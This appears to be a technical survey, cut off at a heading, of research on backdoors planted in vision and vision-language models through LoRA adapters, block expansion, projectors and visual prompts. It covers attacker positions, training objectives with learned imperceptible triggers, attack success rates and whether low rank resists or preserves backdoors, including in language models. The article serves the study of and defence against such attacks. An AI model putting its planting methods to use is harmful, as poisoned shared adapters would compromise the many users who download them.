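# Backdoors in LoRA and other adapters for vision models: what security studies have found and what they have not tested

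## How adapters, visual prompts and backdoors work

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a classifier of satellite photographs might label almost all of them correctly but label a photograph "forest" whenever it has a small red square in one corner.

Large vision models often come as a general model and a small add-on, called an adapter, that fits it to a particular task. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. An adapter takes far less compute to train than the general model and is easy to store and send, but it can carry a backdoor even when the general model is clean. Researchers have also planted backdoors through visual prompts, which add learned pixels or tokens to what the model processes without changing its weights.

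### The vision transformer and two ways to adapt it

Many of the experiments use a vision transformer (ViT). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to pictures with as few changes as possible. The model cuts a picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token, by multiplying its pixel values by a learned matrix. A 224 × 224 pixel picture with 16 × 16 patches gives 196 tokens. The model adds a position vector to each token and puts an extra "class" token in front. The sequence then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a two-layer network (the MLP), which processes every token separately. The attention layer uses weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token. The match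 between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. After the last block, a final layer, the head, converts the class token into a score for each class. The most important version for this report is ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks, vectors of width 768 and about 86 million parameters.

The obvious way to adapt such a model is full fine-tuning, which continues training on pictures from the new task and may change every weight. Each task therefore needs its own complete copy of the model. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared the storage needed for 24 image-classification tasks. Full fine-tuning took about 24 times the storage of one ViT-Base, while the paper's own method took 1.18 times and still beat full fine-tuning on 20 of the 24 tasks.

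That method belongs to parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains a small number of parameters and freezes the rest. Freezing matters for security as well as storage, because anything the model learns from the training data, useful or malicious, has to fit into the few parameters being trained.

### LoRA and the bottleneck adapter

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to learn the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

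W = W₀ + BA

Here W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer's output is h = W₀x + BAx. BA has the same shape as W₀, but its rank is at most r, because A reduces x to r numbers and B maps those numbers to an output that can vary along at most r directions.

Training starts with random Gaussian values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. A constant factor, α/r, scales the update so that changing the rank does not require retuning the training settings. In *Watch Out for the Lifespan*, a study of backdoors in vision transformers, Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre (2025) used a different initialization, PiSSA, which fills A and B from the r largest singular components of W₀ and freezes the remainder.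 They repeated their experiments with the standard initialization and found no difference that would change their conclusions.

After training, a user can keep A and B as a separate file or permanently add BA to W₀. The merged model runs as fast as the original. It also looks like any other model of its size, so someone who receives it has no separate adapter to examine. Hu and colleagues ran their experiments on language models. For GPT-3, using rank 4 on two matrices per block cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

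In ViT-B/16, LoRA usually adapts only the query and value matrices, each 768 × 768. At rank r, each matrix needs 768r parameters for A and 768r for B, or 1,536r in total. Two matrices in each of 12 blocks make 36,864r parameters, or 73,728 at r = 2. A head for ten classes adds 768 × 10 weights and 10 biases, for a total of 81,418. Vuillod and colleagues give the same figure, rounded to 81,400, for a model of 85.9 million parameters, or less than 0.1%. An adapter on all the attention and MLP matrices would have 165,888r parameters, 4.5 times as many at the same rank.

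The bottleneck adapter is older. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small modules into a language model, two per block, each of which replaces a layer's output h by

h + W_up s(W_down h)

W_down projects h from width d to a smaller width m, s is a non-linear function, and W_up projects the result back to width d. With biases, one module has 2md + d + m parameters. Its weights start near zero, so at first it passes h through almost unchanged. In vision transformers, *AdaptFormer* (2022) places a module of this kind beside the MLP instead of after it. (Block expansion, another relative, adds whole new blocks to the frozen stack.)

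The main difference from LoRA is the non-linear function s, which makes it impossible to merge the module into an existing weight matrix. The extra layers therefore stay in the model permanently and slow it down. Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 20 to 30% on GPT-2 medium when it processed one short text at a time. The non-linear step may add little for images. *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) cites the finding behind a variant called RepAdapter, that removing the step does not hurt performance on vision tasks. That finding concerns ordinary accuracy and does not show whether the step helps a module store a trigger.

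### Visual prompts

A visual prompt adapts a frozen model by changing what the model processes. Researchers use the term loosely. In *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose sorting the methods by whether the prompt is added to the pixels or to the tokens.

Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, learned a single pattern v and added it to every picture x, so that the model receives x + v. Their best pattern was a frame around the edge. A frame p pixels wide on a picture with C colour channels, height H and width W has 2Cp(H + W − 2p) values, or 69,840 for a 224 × 224 colour picture with p = 30. Anyone who has the finished pattern can apply it without access to the model's internals, which suits a model that runs behind a web service. How well it works depends heavily on the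 model. On CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions, the frame raised average accuracy over 12 datasets from 54.2% to 78.2%, compared with 83.1% for a newly trained final layer. On models trained on pictures alone, the frame was about 40 percentage points less accurate than a new final layer.

Jia and colleagues insert their prompts into the token sequence as learned vectors. Their "shallow" version adds them only before the first block, and their "deep" version supplies a separate set before every block. With 50 prompts on ViT-Base, the shallow version has 38,400 prompt parameters and the deep version has 460,800. Both versions use the same prompt for every image, whereas some later methods train a small network to generate a new prompt for each one.

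The sizes of these methods on ViT-B/16, leaving out the head, compare as follows.

| Method | Trained parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on query and value, r = 2 | 73,728 | 0.09% |
| LoRA on query and value, r = 32 | 1,179,648 | 1.4% |
| Bottleneck adapters, m = 64, two per block | 2,379,264 | 2.8% |
| Pixel prompt, 30-pixel frame | 69,840 | 0.08% |
| 50 token prompts, first block only | 38,400 | 0.04% |
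| 50 token prompts, every block | 460,800 | 0.5% |

LoRA at rank 2 and the pixel frame have nearly the same number of parameters, but LoRA changes the computation in all 12 blocks, while the frame changes only the input image. Matching parameter counts is therefore not enough to make a comparison between an adapter and a prompt fair.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Most attackers in this literature plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add a trigger to some training examples and train the model to give a chosen answer, the target, whenever the trigger appears. The trigger may be a patch, a faint pattern across the whole picture or, in an image generator, a word in the text prompt. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) distinguish dirty-label attacks, which change a poisoned picture's label to the target, from clean-label attacks, which keep the true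 label. Clean-label attacks are harder to spot by looking through the data because no picture has a wrong label.

Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) recur in the experiments, and an invented example shows how each is calculated. A user has 10,000 satellite pictures in ten equal classes, and an attacker stamps a red square on 500 of them and relabels those as forest. The poisoning rate is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The user trains an adapter on all 10,000 pictures and tests it on 2,000 new ones without the square. It classifies 1,920 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 96%. If an adapter trained on unpoisoned data would have reached 97%, the user could notice only the one-point drop. A researcher then stamps the square on the 1,800 test pictures that do not show forest, and the model classifies 1,746 of them as forest, so the ASR is 97%.

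Some studies include test pictures that already belong to the target class when they calculate the ASR. This hardly matters when the ASR is near 100%, but it matters when the ASR is low, because a model that ignores the trigger still scores about 10% on ten equally sized classes. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured this baseline with clean visual prompts in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*. It was roughly 9 to 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 20% on SVHN, a set of house-number digits in which some digits are more common than others. An ASR of 10% after a defence can therefore mean that the backdoor is gone.

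Poisoning rates need similar care when several people supply data, because the same attack has one rate within each attacker's data and a lower one across the whole system. In experiments by Vuillod and colleagues, 5 of 100 participants each poison 25% of their own pictures, which is about 1.25% of all the pictures in the system.

### Where an attacker can stand

Backdoor studies put the attacker in one of five positions, which differ in how much the attacker controls and what other people do to the weights afterwards.

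An attacker who supplies training data controls the images and sometimes their labels. The victim chooses the adapter, its rank and the length of training, and unknowingly plants the backdoor by training on that data. The attacker cannot inspect the result or try again with different settings.

The publisher of an adapter has far more control, choosing the data, the training objective, the trigger and the finished weights. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this position for language models. The attacker builds a useful LoRA, or downloads someone else's, trains a backdoor into it and uploads it like any other user. The LoRA must still do its advertised job well, because that is why people download it. It is about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the language model it modifies. If the user loads the LoRA without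 further training, they run the weights exactly as the attacker left them. A seller of visual prompts has similar control. In the scenario of Huang and colleagues, customers supply their images, and the seller controls the whole optimisation as well as the shape and location of the prompt.

Federated training lets many participants, or clients, build one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to a few clients, and each trains it on local data and returns the change in weights. The server then averages these changes. A malicious client controls its own data and local training, and in stronger versions of the attack it also edits the update it returns. It does not control the averaging or the other clients, whose training after the attacker leaves may gradually remove the backdoor.

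Model merging combines the weight updates of several fine-tuned models into one model without retraining. An attacker who contributes to a merge fully controls one update, but the person merging chooses the other updates and how much each one counts, so the attacker's update may be scaled down or interfere with the others. Vuillod and colleagues point out that, unlike in federated training, contributors train separately and offline, so the attacker can't adjust over repeated rounds.

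An attacker who supplies the base model controls all the weights that the user later freezes, but does not know which adapter the user will add or what task it will serve. A backdoor in these weights is called an inherited backdoor, and the user's own adapter may contain no backdoor at all. Arazzi and Nocera consider a user who receives such a model without access to its training data or knowledge of any trigger.

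### How people share adapters

The publisher's position matters because public sites distribute adapters in very large numbers. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest of these sites for open models, reports 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) says the site hosts "hundreds of thousands of LoRAs". The best recent detail is on language models. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) listed 8,530 adapter repositories for seven of these models in November 2026. The median rank was 16. Because 1% of the adapters received 30% of the downloads, a single popular poisoned adapter could reach many users. Only 9.5% adapted the query and value matrices alone, the set-up that security experiments on vision transformers tend to use, while three quarters adapted every linear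 layer in the block. A search found no comparable census for image classifiers.

Civitai is the main site for image generators. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 models and add-ons published there between November 2022 and January 2025, of which 94% were adapters and about 4% were complete models. *Customization under Fire* (2026), citing a case study by the cloud company Runpod, reports that 868,069 LoRAs are trained on Civitai each month. If both figures are correct, most LoRAs trained there never become public. Commercial services use adapters too. In the image-generation service studied in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026), 22.3% of requests used at least one LoRA, drawn from a stock of 874.

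*Customization under Fire* reports that users choose LoRAs by preview pictures, titles and community ratings, and have no practical way to check whether a file is safe. The information on an adapter's page can also be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) sampled 80 public language-model adapters at random, and only 6 passed an audit for the base model named on their pages. The usual fault was a mismatch with that base model, which suggests carelessness more than sabotage. Kliukovkin examined 62 research systems for serving many adapters at once, nearly all of them for language models, and found none that addressed whether to admit untrusted adapters.

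## Planting a backdoor in an image classifier through an adapter

An attacker trains a backdoored adapter like a clean one, except that the adapter must also learn to output the attacker's chosen label for images that contain the trigger.

### Training one adapter for two tasks

The usual method minimises the sum of two losses, one for each task:

L_total = L_clean + L_attack

L_clean = average of −log p(y | x)

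L_attack = average of −log p(y* | x with trigger)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the adapted model assigns to the correct class y of a clean picture x, and y* is the attacker's target class. Each loss is close to zero when the model assigns the desired class a probability near 1, and large when that probability is low. The backbone (the original model) stays frozen throughout.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state the objective in this form in *Exposing Functional Fusion*. They make a triggered copy of every picture during training, so the two losses carry equal weight. An attacker who can only poison a victim's data has less influence, because triggered pictures then make up a small share of the average loss.

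Liu and colleagues also train the trigger, a faint pattern over the whole picture that may change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of the full range, too little for a person to see. Training alternates between improving the adapted model and improving the pattern, so the trigger can move towards patterns that the frozen backbone already responds to. This leaves less for the adapter to learn. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses the same effect to attack image encoders, optimising the trigger first so that the backdoor needs only small changes to the weights.

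A learned trigger makes the results harder to interpret, because a pattern optimised against a model can sometimes fool it without any backdoor. Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% for the unmodified vision transformer on one dataset, so the trigger they trained with their own prompt-based attack did not fool the model without a backdoor there. They give no such figure for a trigger trained with LoRA.

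### Why one direction can be enough

In principle, a rank-one LoRA update can keep both losses low, even though the adapter has to preserve the classifier's prediction for one picture and change it for a nearly identical one.

A rank-one update has the form b·tᵀ, a column vector times a row vector. When the layer receives features x, the update adds b(t·x) to the layer's output. This is the vector b scaled by how strongly the features point in the direction of t.

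Suppose the features of a clean picture have a component of 0.1 along t, and the trigger raises it to 3.0. Suppose also that b ends up adding 2 to the target class's score for each unit of that component, and that the true class leads the target by 4 before the update. The update raises the clean picture's target score by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the true class still leads by 3.8 and the prediction does not change. It raises the triggered picture's target score by 3.0 × 2 = 6, which puts the target ahead by 2.

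If these are the only two classes, the loss on the clean picture rises from 0.018 to 0.022, while the loss on the triggered picture falls from 4.02 to 0.13, so training would strongly favor the change. Any strength between about 1.34 and 40 per unit would change the predicted class of the triggered picture but not the clean one, so training doesn't need to find a precise value.

All of this depends on the trigger producing features that ordinary pictures lack. If the components were 1.0 and 1.2 instead, only strengths between about 3.34 and 4 would work. Because the true class leads by a different amount in every picture, no single strength would work for them all. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in image generators, where it is hard to make a low-rank update produce very different results for prompts as similar as "a car" and "a cool car". Attacking an image classifier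 is easier because the attacker can choose a distinctive trigger.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the example from real vision transformers, though it studied complete backdoored ViT-B/16 models from a public collection, not adapters. For each model, the researchers averaged the difference in internal features between paired pictures with and without the trigger, which gave one direction per layer. They chose the most representative direction and removed it from the initial embedding layer and from the output matrices of every attention layer and MLP. Across 33 models with a working backdoor, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was a trigger blended across the whole picture on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset. When the researchers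 instead added the direction to the features of clean pictures, the models assigned 93.7% of them to the target class.

These backdoors therefore depend on something close to a single direction. Karayalçin and colleagues edited matrices throughout the network and needed to know the trigger in advance, so the experiment does not prove that a rank-one change to one matrix could have planted the backdoors.

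### LoRA and block expansion on six datasets

The most direct test of adapters is the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. They used a frozen ViT-B/16 with 16 training images per class from six datasets: ImageNet100 and Caltech101 (objects), OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds), Food101 (dishes), DTD (textures) and UCF101 (human actions). The paper is mainly about an attack through visual prompts, with two adapter attacks as baselines. One uses LoRA at rank 8, and the other uses block expansion with three added blocks.

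Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning of Self-supervised ViTs without Catastrophic Forgetting*, brought block expansion from language models to vision transformers. They divide the model's blocks into equal groups, copy the top block of each group and insert the copy just above it. A transformer block adds its results to the token vectors that pass through it. If the layers producing those results in an inserted block start with weights of zero, the block adds nothing and the expanded model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training then changes only the inserted blocks.

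Block expansion was meant to stop a model from forgetting its original task. On CIFAR-100, without any backdoor, three added blocks reached 88.58% accuracy and rank-8 LoRA reached 88.27%. The block-expanded model kept 74.61% accuracy on its original ImageNet task, compared with 65.99% for LoRA and 25.24% after full fine-tuning. However, adding three blocks to ViT-B/16 permanently increases its size by about 21 million parameters.

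Liu and colleagues obtained the following results with backdoored versions of both methods. The last column gives the accuracy they report for the ViT without any adapter.

| Dataset | LoRA: clean accuracy | LoRA: ASR | Block expansion: clean accuracy | Block expansion: ASR | ViT without adapter: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 89.30% | 100.00% | 90.20% | 98.58% | 86.16% |
| Caltech101 | 92.11% | 99.55% | 92.78% | 99.42% | 94.10% |
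| OxfordPets | 91.68% | 100.00% | 93.75% | 98.94% | 96.87% |
| Food101 | 81.93% | 99.99% | 84.13% | 99.81% | 90.97% |
| DTD | 66.05% | 99.37% | 51.15% | 95.83% | 59.78% |
| UCF101 | 77.61% | 100.00% | 77.80% | 99.97% | 73.93% |

The backdoor worked almost every time, and LoRA had the higher ASR on all six datasets although it was much the smaller module. Low rank was clearly no obstacle to planting a backdoor here, whatever it does to the backdoor's durability. (In the same paper, LoRA's ASR collapsed when the researchers pruned more than 60% of the adapter.)

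LoRA attacks are not always this successful. *Data-Free Backdoor Injection Attacks on Vision Transformers (ViTs)*, a set of undated slides by Espinoza Tarazona and Wei-Kocsis, reports preliminary results for an attacker who lacks the model's training data and uses TinyImageNet as a substitute. The researchers trained a LoRA on the attention layers of EVA-02, a newer vision transformer, with a visible patch as the trigger. The ASR was 60.3%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. The slides contain too little detail to explain the lower ASR, but this attacker was in a weaker position than the one in the benchmark, who trains on pictures from the task itself and also optimises the trigger.

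A rank-8 LoRA on the query and value matrices of ViT-B/16 has 294,912 parameters, but Liu and colleagues report 1.21 million in the benchmark, so they must have adapted other layers too. Rank 8 on every attention and MLP matrix would give 1.18 or 1.33 million, depending on whether the software stores the query, key and value weights as one matrix or three. The results may therefore not hold for smaller query-and-value adapters, though the larger ones tested may be closer to what people share, if image adapters resemble the language-model adapters in Kliukovkin's census. The 31.04 million parameters reported for block expansion are also odd, because three blocks contain about 10 million fewer.

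### Whether the backdoor costs accuracy

On every dataset, LoRA had lower clean accuracy than the paper's own prompt-based attack. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "functional conflict". They argue that an adapter uses the same parameters for every input, so those parameters have to satisfy two contradictory goals at once. In their view, a small module such as LoRA lacks the capacity to do this well, while a large one such as block expansion has the capacity but is slow and bulky.

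The paper includes no comparison run that trains the same LoRA on the same pictures without the attack loss. Its accuracy figures therefore combine any reduction in accuracy from the backdoor with the ordinary limits of a LoRA trained on 16 pictures per class.

The ViT without an adapter is a poor substitute for that control. The backdoored LoRA scored 3 to 6 points higher than the unadapted ViT on ImageNet100, DTD and UCF101, and 2 to 9 points lower on Caltech101, OxfordPets and Food101. The prompt-based attack, which is supposed to avoid the conflict, also scored below the unadapted model on those last three datasets. Part of the loss probably comes from training on so few images, or from a difference in how the researchers scored the unadapted model.

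In *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) trained ordinary LoRAs on five of the same datasets, also using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and 16 pictures per class. They reached 96.4% on Caltech101, 92.4% on OxfordPets, 84.2% on Food101, 72.0% on DTD and 86.7% on UCF101. These figures are higher than the backdoored LoRA's by between 0.7 points (OxfordPets) and 9.1 points (UCF101). The backdoor may have caused the gap, but Zanella and Ben Ayed used rank 2, adapted the query, key and value matrices, and trained CLIP's text encoder as well as its image encoder. Any of these differences could account for several points.

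The block expansion results are a better test of the capacity argument, and they are evidence against it. Block expansion has about 26 times as many parameters as LoRA, so it should have had room for both tasks. Its clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points on five datasets but fell by 14.9 on DTD. Overfitting might explain the drop, since DTD has only 752 training pictures across 47 classes, but OxfordPets has even fewer pictures and shows no such drop. The cause remains unknown without a clean block-expansion run.

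Freezing the backbone did not reliably protect accuracy either. BadViT, an older attack that the paper groups with those that overwrite the backbone, had higher clean accuracy than the LoRA attack on five of the six datasets.

Another problem with the idea of conflict is that LoRA's output BAx depends on the input, even though its weights are fixed after training. In the rank-one example, the same b and t add 0.2 to one picture's target score and 6 to the other's. The network that generates prompts in the rival attack also has fixed weights. Unlike LoRA, it is non-linear and adds tokens, and either difference could be an advantage, but LoRA can also treat clean and triggered pictures differently.

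The paper's appendix derives that the clean and malicious functions fuse under four assumptions: few trainable parameters, overlapping features for clean and triggered pictures, a tendency towards small weights, and joint training on both losses. A jointly trained LoRA satisfies all four, so the argument seems to imply fusion in LoRA as well. Functional conflict remains possible, but the benchmark does not establish it.

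### Segmentation and vision-language models

*BadSAM* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of a different task, did include a clean adapter for comparison. It attacked the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general model that outlines objects in pictures. The researchers added small MLP adapters to help SAM find camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. They poisoned 10% of the training pictures by adding a cartoon icon in one corner and replacing the correct outline with the icon's. The backdoor barely reduced performance on clean pictures. On one measure of how well the outlines matched, where 1 is perfect, the backdoored model scored 0.83 and a model with a clean adapter scored 0.85. Both scored 0.88 on a second measure.

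The attack's success is harder to judge. On pictures with the icon, the backdoored model's outlines matched the attacker's with a score of 0.92, but segmentation models are designed to outline conspicuous objects, and Guan and colleagues do not report how the clean adapter handled the same pictures. It is also unclear how much of the backdoor is in the adapters. The 2023 version of *BadSAM* describes training only the adapters, while the 2024 version describes also training SAM's decoder, the part that produces the outline. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports high success rates for three kinds of backdoor attack on SAM, which confirms that the model is vulnerable but does not isolate the role of adapters.

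A search found no study that planted a backdoor in CLIP through an adapter. In *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) attacked CLIP with little data, but they used learned prompts instead of an adapter.

Models that answer questions about pictures have received more attention. They usually connect an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector. Some researchers call the projector an adapter, but unlike LoRA, it is a standard part of the model and has full weight matrices. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker might confine a backdoor to the projector because the encoder and the language model are public, so anyone could compare them with the originals and notice a change. According to Liu and Zhang, earlier attacks trained either the projector and the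 language model together or a connecting module called the Q-Former, which recent models no longer use.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by training only the projector. *ProjLens* (2026) did this to LLaVA-1.5-7B with 10% poisoned data and reached an ASR between 82% and 98.3% for four kinds of backdoor, including refusals and inserted sentences. Refusal backdoors that used a small patch or a local area of noise failed, reaching only 1.5% and 7.7%. The successful backdoors worked much as in the rank-one example. Clean and triggered pictures both moved in the same direction, towards the attacker's output, but the triggered ones moved further. In the refusal experiment, the model's normalised probability of producing the refusal on a clean picture rose from 13.3% to 50.9%, though it still answered normally.

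Yang and colleagues found where the rank-one description stops being accurate. When they compared the main directions of a backdoored projector's weight change with those of a clean one, most nearly coincided, but one was almost at right angles to anything in the clean update. Removing such directions brought the ASR to about zero. Keeping only those directions also gave a low ASR, so the backdoor needed the directions that the projector uses for its normal task as well. This is compatible with a result in *ProjLens*, where restoring just a low-rank part of the weight change raised the ASR from 0 to 89.1%, because that part can include directions that serve both purposes. A backdoor that makes a model write a whole sentence may rely more on these shared directions than one that only raises a single class score.

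## Whether a low-rank update resists backdoors

Low rank might make a backdoor harder to plant when a user trains an adapter on data that contains poisoned examples, and harder to remove when a user trains a clean adapter on a base model that already contains the backdoor. Studies of language models have found both effects when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. There is much less evidence for vision models.

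### The kernel of a LoRA layer

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on poisoned data. Its theory uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output for another.

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x. One small step of gradient descent on another input x′ changes f(x) by about

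−η × K(x, x′) × (slope of the loss at x′)

Here η is the learning rate, and the kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the trained parameters. If the kernel is zero, training on x′ does not affect the prediction for x. A real network's kernel changes during training, but an infinitely wide network's kernel keeps its initial value, so the kernel calculated at the start can be used to describe all of training.

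Consider a single layer with output h = Wx, where x has n values. The gradient of one output with respect to its row of W is simply x, so full fine-tuning has the kernel

K_full = xᵀx′ = xᵀ I x′

where I is the identity matrix. With LoRA, the output is h = W₀x + BAx, and only A and B are trainable. B starts at zero, which makes the gradient with respect to A zero as well. The gradient of one output with respect to its row of B is Ax, so

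K_LoRA = (Ax)ᵀ(Ax′) = xᵀ AᵀA x′

LoRA therefore replaces I with AᵀA, and the difference between the kernels depends on the matrix AᵀA − I. The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how much of the kernel LoRA loses in each direction.

AᵀA maps n values to r and back to n, so n − r of its eigenvalues are zero. The other r are the same as those of AAᵀ. If the entries of A are random with mean zero and variance σ², each diagonal entry of AAᵀ is a sum of n squares, so it is about nσ². Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of n products with random signs, which mostly cancel. AAᵀ is therefore close to nσ² times the identity, and its eigenvalues are about nσ². Standard LoRA software sets σ² to 1/(3n), so these eigenvalues are about 1/3.

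Subtracting the identity lowers every eigenvalue by 1, so the eigenvalues of AᵀA − I are about −2/3 (r times) and −1 (n − r times). None is positive, so LoRA's kernel K(x, x) is never larger than that of full fine-tuning. The preprint's theorem lists the eigenvalues of the difference as nσ² and 0, but those belong to AᵀA. This error does not affect the argument, because the theorem also correctly describes the difference as negative semi-definite, which rules out positive eigenvalues.

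The value of 1/3 is accurate only when r is much smaller than n. In BERT-large, the language model in the main experiments, most layers have n = 1,024. Under random-matrix theory, the non-zero eigenvalues of AᵀA lie between about 0.28 and 0.40 at rank 8, and between about 0.03 and 0.97 at rank 512.

### From a smaller kernel to a weaker backdoor

With a smaller kernel, each poisoned example changes the model less per training step. At rank 8 and n = 1,024, the kernel of a typical input is r/(3n), or about 0.3%, of its value under full fine-tuning. However, the effect of clean examples shrinks just as much, and a user can compensate with a higher learning rate. Kernel size alone therefore does not explain why LoRA would learn the task but not the backdoor.

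Liang and colleagues therefore also consider direction. A backdoor has to change the prediction for a triggered input and preserve it for a nearly identical clean one. This is easiest when the gradients for the two inputs are almost at right angles, because training on one then barely affects the other. LoRA initially ignores n − r directions, which leaves fewer ways to separate the two inputs. If two inputs have features exactly at right angles and a random A reduces each to r numbers, the cosine of the angle between the results is typically about 1/√r in size, or 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.04 at rank 512. Learning the trigger therefore interferes more with the clean task at low rank.

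By the same reasoning, LoRA should make a model more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker mislabels examples to make the model less accurate. This attack works better when the mislabeled examples affect the same directions of the weight update as the clean ones, and LoRA makes that overlap more likely.

The theory assumes an infinitely wide network in which only one layer differs between the two methods, although an appendix extends it to LoRA on every linear layer. It also describes A as it is at the start of training. In a real LoRA, B is no longer zero after the first step, so A begins to learn and can align with the trigger, as the rank-one backdoor in the previous section requires.

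The theorem also leaves out LoRA's scaling factor α/r, which Liang and colleagues discuss separately. The kernel is multiplied by the square of this factor, which is 4 in their experiments (α = 16, r = 8). The non-zero eigenvalues of LoRA's kernel therefore become about 4/3 instead of 1/3, so in those eight directions the kernel is larger than that of full fine-tuning. The argument that LoRA initially ignores most directions still holds, but its kernel is no longer smaller for every input.

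### Experiments with poisoned text

Liang and colleagues tested the predictions by training BERT-large on six text-classification tasks, repeating each run five times. For the backdoor attack, they added a fixed string to 0.1% to 0.45% of the training texts and changed their labels to the target label. They then measured accuracy on test texts containing the same string. Lower accuracy means a more effective backdoor.

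LoRA at rank 8 resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30%, on tasks such as SST-2 (the sentiment of sentences from film reviews) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). On CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, the two methods resisted it about equally well. Both had similar accuracy on texts without the trigger, so LoRA had not avoided the backdoor by failing to learn the task.

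The researchers also varied the rank from 4 to 512 with 0.15% of the data poisoned. Higher ranks made the model more vulnerable to the backdoor, while accuracy after clean training stayed stable.

Untargeted poisoning gave the opposite result, as the theory predicts. When the researchers flipped 5 to 35% of the labels at random, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as they flipped more. With 30% of labels flipped, LoRA's accuracy dropped sharply when the rank was below a threshold, about 16 on SST-2. Lowering the rank to resist backdoors may therefore make a model more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning.

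The learning rate was ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, which complicates the comparison. A higher rate should normally help a model learn a backdoor, so it probably doesn't explain LoRA's resistance. But it could explain part of the damage from flipped labels, because a model that learns faster may also fit wrong labels faster.

The attack also used very few poisoned examples, since 0.15% of SST-2's roughly 67,000 training sentences is about 100. Training lasted at most 10,000 steps of eight sentences each, so the model saw each poisoned sentence only once or twice. The experiment therefore shows that LoRA learns a backdoor from rare examples more slowly, but it does not show whether LoRA would resist after many more passes over the data. Liang and colleagues ran no experiments on images, and a search found no image version of the comparison.

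### Backdoors that the base model already contains

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied inherited backdoors in the language models BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA. The attacker trains a backdoor into the whole base model using a public dataset that resembles the user's, such as a different set of film reviews. The user then fine-tunes the model on clean data. The trigger was either a rare string or an ordinary sentence. Before fine-tuning, each base model had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%.

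The following table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after clean fine-tuning for each of the three models and two triggers. The LoRAs had rank 8 or 16. CR is a set of customer reviews.

| Task | LoRA: range | LoRA: average | Full fine-tuning: range | Full fine-tuning: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87–100% | 98% | 9–78% | 36% |
| CR | 84–100% | 96% | 20–100% | 55% |
| CoLA | 99.8–100% | 100% | 98–100% | 99.6% |

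LoRA almost never removed the backdoor. Full fine-tuning often weakened it but was far from reliable at removing it, since LLaMA still had an attack success rate of 90% or more on CR with either trigger.

The CoLA results are hard to interpret because the attacker's target label, 0, marks a sentence as ungrammatical. Inserting a stray string or an unrelated sentence can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so even a model without a backdoor might give many triggered sentences that label.

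The user's training data also affects whether a backdoor survives. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming and arithmetic reduced the attack success rate of a backdoor in a sentiment task to 67%. Mixing in clean sentiment examples to preserve the model's skill at that task brought the rate back to 100%. Freezing some of the parameters also preserved the original task, and it left the backdoor fully intact.

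### Why LoRA leaves the backdoor in place

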